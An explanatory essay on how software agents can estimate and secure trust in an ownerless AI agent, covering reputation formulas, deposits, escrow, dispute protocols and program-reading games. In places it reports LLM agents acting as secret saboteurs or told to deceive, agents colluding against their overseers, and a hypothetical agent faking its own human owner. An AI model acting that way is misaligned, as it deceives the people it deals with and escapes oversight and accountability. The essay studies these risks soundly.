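Agents with the same probability of compliance can be very different to work with. Suppose one agent accepts every request and carries out 72% of them, while another accepts 75% of requests and carries out 96% of those. Both comply with 72% of requests, but the first accepts and then fails to carry out 28% of all requests, compared with 3% for the second. The second agent's refusals also usually come early enough for the requester to find another agent.

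Suppose R has agreed to book the lorry. P no longer needs to estimate the probability of acceptance, only the probability of delivery.

### Competence and willingness

Computational trust is the study of how a program can put a number on its trust in another agent and act on that number. The computer scientist Stephen Marsh proposed one of the first models in 1994. In *And so, to Calculations*, a later book chapter, he explains that the model compares how much one agent trusts another in a situation with how much trust the situation requires:

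trust in R for this job = utility × importance × general trust in R

trust required = (perceived risk / perceived competence) × importance

Suppose P rates the job's utility at 0.8 and its importance at 0.9, and has a general trust in R of 0.7. P's trust in R for this job is then about 0.50. If the risk is 0.4 and R's competence is 0.8, the job requires trust of 0.45, so P goes ahead. If the company's dissolution lowers P's general trust in R to 0.5, its trust in R for the job falls to 0.36 and P looks elsewhere, even though it considers R as competent as before.

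The inputs are subjective. Marsh lets an agent estimate its general trust by averaging its past experiences or, if it is an optimist, by taking the best of them, so two agents with identical histories could disagree about R. Importance appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out and doesn't affect the decision.

In *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems), Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) treat trust as a bet on another agent, and an agent decides whether to delegate a task by how much it trusts the other. They separate the belief that an agent is able to do something from the belief that it is willing to, and object to reducing trust to a single probability because this hides the reason for any doubt. P needs to know the reason to choose a remedy. If R lacks access to the carrier's booking system, P can give it a login. If R would rather not book the lorry, a login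 won't help, but an offer of computing credit might.

Once P supplies a login, R should be as good at booking lorries as before, but its willingness is much less certain now that the company no longer directs it. If P used to put both R's competence and its willingness at 95%, it estimated the chance that R would carry out a request at 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If P now lowers only willingness, to 80%, the estimate falls to 76%.

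### Estimating delivery from a record

P can base its estimate on R's delivery record. Suppose R accepted 20 requests for refrigerated lorries before 3 March and delivered 18. The simplest estimate is 18/20, or 90%. This method is unreliable for short records, because an agent that had delivered its only order would score 100%.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, offer a better method, which takes its name from the beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a probability. Before seeing any evidence, P treats every delivery rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If R then delivers r times and fails s times, P's estimate for the next order is

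(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This has the same effect as adding one imaginary delivery and one imaginary failure to the record. With no record, the estimate is 1/2. After one delivery it is 2/3, and after R's 18 deliveries and two failures it is 19/22, or about 0.86. As the record grows, the two imaginary orders matter less and the estimate approaches the actual rate.

The formula assumes that R had the same chance of delivering each order. It also counts every failure the same way, whether R forgot to book or the carrier had no lorries left. P should therefore note the reason for each failure and, where it can, use records of jobs similar to order 118. R's success with ordinary vans would be weaker evidence about that order.

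Some trust systems for language-model agents assess the quality of messages rather than whether agents carry out requests. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes one that scores each message on six qualities, including factual accuracy and clarity, and records each agent's violations. It could warn P about misleading messages. But "I will book the lorry" can be clear and relevant whether or not R goes on to book one, so P still needs a record of whether R has done what it agreed to do.

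### How much the old record should count

R built its record under the company's supervision. P could ignore everything before 3 March, but that would throw away good evidence about R's competence. P could instead count each old order as a fraction of an order. At one fifth, the 18 deliveries count as 3.6 and the two failures as 0.4, so the estimate is 4.6/6, or about 0.77.

| Weight of the old record | Deliveries counted | Failures counted | Estimate |
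|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 18 | 2 | 0.86 |
| One half | 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One fifth | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.77 |
| One tenth | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

P has to judge how much weight to give R's old record. It should give the record more weight if R used to work for weeks without help, and less if staff corrected R's bookings every day. R could show P its logs as evidence.

Discounting reflects P's ignorance about an agent more than suspicion of it. It moves the estimate towards 0.5, the value assumed when P knows nothing about an agent. This is not a measured rate for agents without owners. If P had evidence that such agents usually fail, it should start from a lower value.

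Jøsang and Ismail discount old feedback with a "forgetting factor" that reduces its weight each time new feedback arrives. With a factor of 0.9, an order from ten orders ago counts for about a third as much as the latest one. This method suits gradual change. R's circumstances changed on a known date, so a single cut at 3 March fits better, although P could use both.

Discounting the record also makes the estimate respond faster to new evidence. If R delivers its next two orders, the estimate rises from 0.77 to 6.6/8, or about 0.83. If R instead fails to deliver the next order, it falls to 4.6/7, or about 0.66. With the old record at full weight, one failure would lower the estimate only from 0.86 to 0.83.

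### When the estimate is high enough

Whether 0.77 is good enough depends on what P could gain or lose. Let b be P's gain if it relies on R and R delivers, and c its loss if R doesn't, both compared with using another router. If p is the probability of delivery, relying on R is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. P should therefore rely on R if

p > c / (b + c)

Suppose R finds cheaper lorries than the other router, so b is 10, but a missed collection would spoil the goods, so c is 40. The threshold is 40/50, or 0.8. At the old estimate of 0.86, relying on R is worth about 3.2 on average. At 0.77 it is worth about −1.7, so P should use the other router.

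This result depends on how much P discounts the old record. The estimate exceeds 0.8 if the record is weighted above 0.3, so P would rely on R if it gave the record half weight. When reasonable weights lead to opposite decisions, P would do better to change the terms of the request than to look for the perfect discount.

One way is to arrange a fallback. Suppose P can pay 2 to hold a lorry with another carrier until 9 March, so that if R fails, P loses 10 instead of 40. Including the fee, P gains 8 if R delivers and loses 12 if it doesn't. The threshold falls to 12/20, or 0.6, and relying on R is worth about 3.3 on average. With the fallback, P does slightly better with the newly independent R than it did with the old R and no fallback.

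P could also start with a request where failure would do less harm relative to the benefit of success, such as a pallet of tinned food that can wait a day. If b is 2 and c is 3, the threshold is 0.6, so P can send the order. After two such deliveries, P's estimate would be 0.83 and it could trust R with an order like 118. Reducing the size of the order isn't enough by itself, because if b and c both shrink to a tenth, the threshold is still 0.8.

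This works only if R treats small and large orders alike. An agent that planned to cheat on a large order would still deliver the tinned food perfectly. Jøsang and Ismail describe a reputation as an asset that its owner can cash in through one large fraud, and suggest giving more weight to feedback from valuable transactions. Under that rule, P could infer little from two pallets of tinned food about how R would handle a lorryload of fresh fish.

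### Ratings from other agents

P can learn faster by asking R's other customers. In the beta system, P adds their counts to its own, as long as no order is counted twice. But a customer may be mistaken or dishonest, so Jøsang and Ismail also discount each report according to the reputation of the agent that gave it.

Suppose Q, another retailer's agent, reports that R has delivered nine orders and missed one since 3 March. P has checked eight earlier reports from Q, and all were correct. Under Jøsang and Ismail's formula, Q's ten orders count as only 3.6 deliveries and 0.4 failures. If P adds these to its own discounted record, its estimate for R becomes 8.2/10, or 0.82, which is just enough for order 118. If P had never dealt with Q, the formula would have given the report no weight.

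Customers often have reasons to give inaccurate ratings. Yu and Singh, in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite research by Resnick and others on the auction site eBay. Ratings there were almost always positive, and buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated, which suggests that people returned favours and took revenge. Q might likewise praise R to keep receiving good service.

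Ratings can also be fraudulent. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

With software, one person can do the same thing alone by creating a hundred agents that praise each other, which is known as a Sybil attack. Open systems such as ERC-8004's reputation registry are particularly vulnerable to it. P could discard ratings that differ sharply from the majority, but if most of the raters were fake, this would discard the honest ratings. Ignoring raters that P has no experience with is a stronger defence, because each fake agent would first have to earn P's confidence. But P would also ignore honest strangers, which may be the only other agents that have used R since 3 March.

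### Newcomers and changes of name

An agent with a bad record can make itself look new by changing its name. Suppose an agent has delivered two orders out of 20. P's estimate for it is 3/22, or about 0.14. If the agent returns under a new name, its estimate rises to 0.5 under the uniform prior. P could remove much of this gain by starting strangers lower, for example with three imaginary failures instead of one, which gives 0.25. But an honest newcomer would then need 12 deliveries in a row, instead of four, to pass the threshold of 0.8.

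*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses a model to show that this trade-off is hard to avoid. Players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gets 2. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the past moves made under each name.

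If names are permanent, nearly everyone cooperates, because other players punish a defector in the next round. A player who can freely change names can defect, collect a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer. Players could respond by refusing to cooperate with anyone after a single defection, but then one accidental defection would end cooperation permanently.

In a sturdier arrangement, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who take advantage of them some of the time. A player who defects and starts again under a new name then loses more than it gains, so established players cooperate with each other. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff is about 0.95 instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Some distrust of honest newcomers is therefore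 unavoidable when players can change names freely.

Dues can take several forms. Friedman and Resnick report that when strangers traded playing cards online, the one without a reputation had to send their card first. R could similarly book the lorry before P pays, or charge less at first. In their model, dues that benefit established players waste less than a slow start with low stakes. P gains from a lower price, whereas if R is kept on small orders, neither agent benefits from larger ones. But P can't learn from a low price whether R will deliver, so it may still want a trial order.

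R has an advantage over a true newcomer because it can use its old key to show that the record belongs to it. Even at one fifth of its weight, the record raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.77. R would lose this advantage if it changed its name, so it has a reason to keep the name and behave well under it.

Friedman and Resnick consider two alternatives to dues. One is an entry fee for each new name, which would let players trust newcomers at once, but no single fee suits everyone. In their example, wealthy players care a hundredth as much about money as poor players do. A player gains 1 by defecting and returning, so the fee would have to exceed 100 to deter a wealthy player. A poor player would stay out, because they expect to gain only 10 from a lifetime in the game. R, which has computing credit but no income, is in the poor player's position.

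The other option is to let each person obtain only one identifier in a given community. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies a pseudonym without seeing it. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never reads. People can't escape a bad reputation by changing pseudonyms, and nobody learns their real names. The intermediary might still guess who is behind a pseudonym if it appears just after an application, so people should wait a while before using theirs.

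Such identifiers burden honest newcomers less than the other defences in the model, and would achieve nearly full cooperation there without shutting out the poor. They are much harder to apply to software. The intermediary has to know when two applications come from the same applicant, but anyone can copy an agent and apply again for the copy. The intermediary could allow one identifier per responsible person, but that would exclude R, which has no such person.

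### When knowing whom to trust is not enough

A good estimate is useless unless the agent acts on it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models that negotiated repeatedly in groups of five. Each negotiation concerned a project with five issues, such as budget and location, and each issue had four options. Every agent had private scores for the options and a minimum total it would accept.

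Five agents took turns proposing a deal, which needed four votes to pass. They had up to 15 rounds to agree. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail and tried to look like an ordinary tough negotiator. Every negotiation had at least one deal that suited all four honest agents, so they could pass it without the saboteur.

The same five agents negotiated 20 times, and the researchers ran each version of the experiment ten times. After each negotiation, every agent updated its trust score for each of the others, and it carried only these scores into the next negotiation. In one version, the model counted good and bad behaviour and a program applied the beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9. In others, the model either used a list of five measures, such as how often an agent's vote blocked a deal, or chose its own criteria.

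Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the main set of negotiations, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth meeting. The beta formula was the most dependable method, with rates of about 90% or more for both models. It worked mainly by raising honest agents' scores to between 0.75 and 0.80. The saboteur's score stayed near 0.5 because the agents recorded little bad behaviour against it. P should therefore treat a clean record as a good sign only if it also contains deliveries.

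Yet these scores alone didn't significantly increase the number of agreements. Between 47% and 64.5% of negotiations still failed. The researchers then gave Grok agents the same scores and instructions on how to use them in proposals and votes. The table shows the results for groups with one hard bargainer, an agent that held out for more than its minimum. Without any trust scores, these groups agreed in 45.5% of negotiations.

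| How the agents calculated trust | Agreement with scores only | Agreement with the same scores and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Beta formula | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| List of five measures | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| The model's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

Each percentage comes from 200 negotiations. Grok agents did worse when the instructions came with random scores, or with a score of 0.5 for everyone, than with real scores, so the instructions didn't work by themselves. In groups with two hard bargainers, adding instructions to the same scores raised agreement by only 3.5 to 8 percentage points, which could have been chance.

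The agents' private reasoning suggests why many negotiations failed. A hard bargainer voted against a good deal from an honest agent, and the deal failed because the saboteur voted against it too. The hard bargainer usually knew which agent was the saboteur, but it realised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote would decide the outcome. One agent reasoned that the deal would fail whatever it did.

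The size of the problem depends on the model. Gemini agents identified the saboteur well but often didn't act on their trust scores, and instructions made no significant difference to them. GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash reached agreement about 95% of the time without trust scores, so they had little to gain from using them. The study had only one saboteur per group, and voting on a deal is different from deciding whether to rely on one agent's promise.

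Still, P could easily make a similar mistake. If P is a language model and sees only R's estimate of 0.77, it may treat that as high enough and send the order. P's developers should also give it the threshold, in an instruction such as "use another router for refrigerated orders unless R's estimate is above 0.8". They should then test whether P follows the instruction, or have an ordinary program make the comparison.

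## What can stand in for a guarantee

P puts the chance that R will book the lorry for order 118 at 0.77, but P needs at least 0.8. P could look for more evidence. It could also make R more likely to book the lorry by changing what R stands to gain or lose. The logistics company's contract with the retailer used to do this. Without the contract, P has to combine weaker substitutes.

### Deposits and escrow

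Suppose another shipper offers 40 to R for the refrigerated lorry that R has promised to P. P can guard against R accepting by asking it to leave a deposit with a third party. R gets the deposit back if it delivers, and loses the deposit if the third party finds that R broke its promise.

Let g be R's gain from breaking the promise, D the deposit, and d the probability that the third party detects the breach. Breaking the promise is worth g − dD to R on average, and keeping it is worth 0. Keeping the promise therefore pays if

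d × D ≥ g

With a gain of 40 and an 80% chance of detection, the deposit must be at least 40 / 0.8 = 50. If the chance of detection were 40%, it would have to be at least 100.

The third party may also make the opposite mistake and take the deposit of an agent that delivered. If it does this with probability f, the condition becomes (d − f) × D ≥ g. With f at 10%, the minimum deposit rises to about 57, and an honest agent loses about 5.7 per order on average. P would have to pay the agent that much more to make the work worthwhile.

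A deposit deters only an agent that cares about losing it, and it won't stop R from forgetting a booking. But it can compensate P, which would lose 40 if the goods spoiled. If P received the deposit of 50 in 80% of failures, it would recover its loss on average and could use R even at an estimate of 0.77. However, P would gain 10 whenever the third party confirmed a failure, which gives P a reason to complain about good work.

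Hu and Rong note that deposits don't prevent undetected misbehaviour and may favour wealthy agents. R isn't wealthy, but escrow would reduce the deposit it needs. P pays the fee to the third party in advance, and R receives it only after delivering. If the fee is 20, R stands to lose that as well as its deposit, so a deposit of 30 is enough. R could also build up a deposit by leaving its fees from small orders with the third party.

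### Who judges delivery

Ethereum's ERC-8004 standard includes a validation registry, where an agent asks a validator to check its work and the validator records a score from 0 to 100. Some validators might repeat the job with their own money at stake, but the standard leaves rewards and penalties to each validation service, so the registry holds no deposits. The agent chooses its validator, so P should decide beforehand which validators it will accept. A validator could repeat R's search to check whether R picked the cheapest carrier, but that wouldn't show whether the lorry arrived.

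Even a perfect record of R's actions may not settle a dispute. Stone (2026) argues in *ADRP*, an Internet-Draft for an agent dispute resolution protocol, that proving what an agent did does not prove that it met the customer's requirements. Stone reports that about 40% of cases at Kleros, a decentralised arbitration service, depend on ambiguous specifications.

The draft therefore asks the customer to list acceptance criteria before the work starts. For order 118, a program could check that the booking is for a refrigerated lorry on 10 March, and that the lorry's temperature log never goes above 5°C. A criterion such as "the fish arrives in good condition" needs an arbitrator. If the customer raises no dispute within a set period, such as 72 hours, the payment goes to the supplier.

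Small transactions in the lowest tier settle at once and allow no disputes. The other tiers work as follows.

| | Middle tier, up to $1,000 | Top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Time to raise a dispute | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Filing fee | 10% of the value, from $1 to $100 | 10% of the value, from $50 to $1,000 |
| Who decides | A panel of AI arbitrators | A panel of human arbitrators |
| Target time for a ruling | 4 hours | 24 hours |
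| How long escrow holds the money | 7 days | 21 days |

The winner gets the filing fee back, which discourages frivolous complaints without penalising good ones. The draft is still unsettled in places. If the arbitrators miss their deadline, the buyer gets a refund under the draft's table of parameters, but its text recommends holding the money and appointing a new panel. SwarmSync.AI, the company behind the draft, would also choose the pool of arbitrators.

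R's main difficulty is that only principals can file a dispute. An agent can flag a problem, but the flag lapses unless the agent's principal acts on it. A principal must also have signed an arbitration policy before its agent can use the upper tiers. R has no principal, so it could use only the tier without disputes. R and P would do better to agree on evidence that neither controls. For example, the escrow holder could release the fee when the carrier's records show that it collected the goods.

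### Repeated dealing

Future business can work like a deposit. Suppose R and P play a prisoner's dilemma each morning, with the payoffs from *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Let δ, the discount factor, be the value R places on a payoff tomorrow relative to the same payoff today. It includes the chance that there will be no tomorrow. Suppose P cooperates until R defects and never cooperates again after that:

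1. If R always cooperates, it gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3 / (1 − δ).
2. If R defects today, it gets 5 now and 1 on every later day, which equals 5 + δ / (1 − δ).
3. Cooperating is at least as good if δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

An agent that may vanish has a lower δ. If R values tomorrow at 99% of today but has a 10% chance of disappearing overnight, δ is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. This is high enough for R to cooperate on ordinary orders, but may not be for a large one. Suppose R could get 20 by defecting on one valuable order. It would gain 17 that day and lose 2 on every later day, so it would cooperate only if δ were at least 17/19, or about 0.895. R would therefore keep its promises for weeks and then break the most valuable one. The future loss nearly equals the gain from defecting, so a deposit of 1 would be enough to make R cooperate, even if defecting carried only an 80% chance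 of losing it.

A known final day is a bigger problem. If both agents know that R will stop on 31 March, R has no future business to lose that day and will defect. Both can foresee this, so R has nothing to lose on 30 March either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. An expiry date in R's announcement gives useful notice, but it could weaken R's reason to cooperate unless R might renew. P should rely on deposits for the last few orders. It should also remember that R may know when its credit will run out even if P doesn't.

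Repeated dealing would not deter R if it could change its name without losing anything, because it could find a new trusting partner each day and get 5 instead of 3.

The condition makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it, because two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium. The evidence on language models is mixed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that remembering more of the past weakened agents' intention to cooperate, even though their instructions gave a 99% chance of another round, far above the threshold of 0.5. A high chance of further rounds is therefore not enough by itself to sustain cooperation.

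### Programs that read each other

Two agents that will never meet again can still cooperate if each can see how the other will decide. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

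*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's example, a program now known as CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If R and P both submit CliqueBot in the game above, each gets 3. If P submits anything else, R's CliqueBot defects and P gets at most 1. P therefore has no reason to switch, even though the game is played only once.

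The weakness is that the programs must match character by character. If P's developers renamed a variable or added a space, the programs would work the same way but defect against each other. Strangers are unlikely to have written matching code.

Later researchers used proofs instead of matching. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, up to a maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one, so no program can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

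Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Anyone who reads the program can prove that it will cooperate if a short enough proof of cooperation exists. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, turns a proof of that conditional statement into a proof of cooperation.

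Proofs about ordinary software are much harder. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers them hopeless in practice when an adversary wrote the program. Another approach is to run the other program and see what it does, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. Caspar Oesterheld's solution gives each program a small chance of cooperating without running the simulation, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. In a 2013 tournament that Glass recounts, programs could read each other's code, but the top three ignored it and played randomly.

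### Language models as readers

Language models can judge code without a formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, judged 88% of the programs correctly when their class names were hidden, and 84% when nearly all the names in the code were meaningless. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the test didn't cover how a program would treat a partner that might retaliate, which is closer to what P needs to know about R.

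The researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write and revise programs over ten rounds. Some agents aimed only for a high score, some were also told to avoid deception, and others were told to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. Programs used the opponent's code most in the first round, and later versions relied more on how the opponent had behaved.

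The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful types spread, and found that reading code made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents could be stable, but so could a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents that cared only about their score took over.

Glass used strategies written in ordinary language instead of code. In each encounter, one player could share a sum equally or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the first player's strategy required. Of the nine strategies, Mirror won. It shares if and only if the other player would share with it. Generous, which always shares, came eighth. Selfish, which never shares, came last because every strategy except Generous refused to share with it.

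The payoffs favoured cooperation, since receiving one share made up for giving about five. The judge also applied each strategy as written, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another. R, however, could show P one set of instructions and run on another, so P would need evidence that they were the same. Even then, a language model may not follow its instructions.

A smaller commitment is more practical. R and P could let a short program that both can read handle the exchange. The program releases P's fee if the carrier confirms collection by a deadline and returns it otherwise. Neither agent has to predict the other's behaviour, although both have to trust the carrier's confirmation.

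Transparency can also help agents cooperate against someone else. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to agents with only partial information about each other, and found in prisoner's dilemma experiments that more transparency led to more cooperation. They treat this as a model of agents colluding against the people who oversee them. P would benefit if R could read its code, but might lose if R and a rival router could read each other's code and agree to keep prices high.

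### Sanctions by other agents

Other agents can punish R by refusing to deal with it. Suppose R has ten customers like P, each worth 2 a day to it. If only P leaves after R cheats on the large order, R needs a discount factor of about 0.895 to stay honest. If all ten leave, R loses 20 a day, and the required factor falls to 17/37, or about 0.46. A shared norm of refusing to deal with agents that break promises can therefore deter an agent that no single customer could deter alone.

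The norm may weaken if some customers keep dealing with cheats. Glass explains that when there are no selfish players, players who always share do just as well as those who share conditionally. Unconditional sharers can then become common, and a selfish newcomer can exploit them. Cooperation coalition, the strategy that finished second in the tournament, addressed this by refusing to share with selfish players or with anyone who shared with them.

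Another strategy, Chivalry, which finished third, treated each player as that player would treat someone who always shared. Cooperation coalition punished generous players, and Chivalry punished it for doing so. Two groups of agents could likewise each follow a sensible norm and still punish each other.

If R cheated P and another retailer's agent kept using R, punishing that agent too would put more pressure on R. But a false accusation, like the one against Ash on Moltbook, would then also harm the accused agent's customers. P should publish its complaint with the evidence, such as R's signed promise and the carrier's record, so that other agents can judge for themselves.

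### The Legal Context Protocol

A customer can normally sue a supplier that breaks a contract. P's retailer can't sue R, which has no legal standing, or the company, which no longer exists. Better records don't solve this problem, as the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) illustrates.

The American Arbitration Association, which runs a dispute resolution service, launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) in June 2026 with the technology company Integra Ledger. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes it as an open standard for finding a transaction's terms beforehand and proving them afterwards. According to LCP's *The Standard*, a service only needs to publish a small file at a fixed address on its domain, with a link to its terms. Services can add more, and LCP's *Appendix E* explains the legal significance of four levels.

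| Level | What it adds | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A link to the terms | The buyer could have read them |
| 2 | A fingerprint of the terms, recorded with the transaction | Which version applied |
| 3 | The buyer's signature over the fingerprint | The buyer accepted those terms |
| 4 | A dispute process, a jurisdiction and contacts | Where and how to seek a remedy |

At level 2, each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree, either can recalculate the fingerprint from its copy and compare it with the recorded one. The comparison would expose a supplier that rewrote its terms after a failed delivery.

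The American Arbitration Association says that LCP "does not make an agreement enforceable". US law recognises contracts that software forms without human review, but Legal Context Protocol's appendix notes that no binding authority settles whether accepting terms at level 1 commits an agent's principal. R's case is more basic because it has no principal to commit. Even if R published excellent terms and named an arbitrator, and P could prove exactly what the terms were, nobody would be there to pay an award.

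LCP could help P more in its dealings with the carrier, which is a company. The retailer could contract directly with the carrier and use R only to choose the carrier. If the lorry didn't come, the retailer would have a claim against the carrier. It would have no claim if R had simply chosen badly, but a bad choice usually causes a smaller loss.

### Whether to allow agents without owners

*Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026), the white paper behind LCP, calls for an identifiable human at the start of every chain of authority. It says that an agent "has no independent legal existence" and that payment from a pure cryptocurrency wallet leaves the other side with no recourse. It would accept weaker identity checks for a two-dollar purchase than for a five-million-euro contract, but would require an identifiable person in both cases. The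 identity company Idemia takes a similar view, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*.

This position gives victims somebody to pursue. It would also stop R from finishing orders that its customers still want, unless someone took responsibility for R. It does nothing about agents whose operators ignore the rule.

A second approach is to let unowned agents exist but restrict what they can join. Hu and Rong's tiers work this way, and Stone's draft does so in effect. Hu and Fangting expect something similar on blockchains, where nobody may be able to switch an agent off. Websites could stop listing it, issuers of digital currencies could freeze its funds, and data providers could refuse to serve it. Each service can act without waiting for a universal register of agents, but an agent may move to services that don't impose such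 restrictions.

Unowned agents could instead post a deposit as security. The victim can collect from it without a lawsuit, even if nobody knows who built the agent. But it covers harm only up to its own size. A deposit of 50 would fully cover P's loss on a spoiled order worth 40, but only a small part of a loss of 10,000.

A deposit suits bookings whose failure would cost a known, modest amount. Bookings that involve large sums or could injure someone need a person who is responsible for them. The line between the two is hard to draw because many small bookings can add up to a large loss.

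### An heir for every agent

Hu and Fangting explore the strictest position in ERC-42424, their fictional standard dated 20 February 2035, which requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody does, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a community-governed commons.

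If a director of the logistics company had owned R and then died, an heir could have taken over correcting R's mistakes. But the heir might not want the job, and Hu and Fangting leave open whether an heir could refuse. They also point out that transferring valuable agents on proof of death rewards people who falsely report a death.

Hu and Fangting's most serious objection is that an agent could supply a sham owner. The register would show a verified human and an heir, but the agent would control both and inherit itself. Stricter identity checks would make this harder but also make a false identity more valuable, so they see no permanent solution. Compliance is also voluntary, because an open blockchain can't force an agent to adopt the standard.

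This is a thought experiment, and no agent is known to have done it. But the objection applies to any rule that treats a register entry as proof of responsibility. If R presented a new owner, P should ask that owner to answer questions, sign a guarantee and show that they could pay, because a named owner who can't be found is worth less to P than a deposit of 50 held by somebody else.
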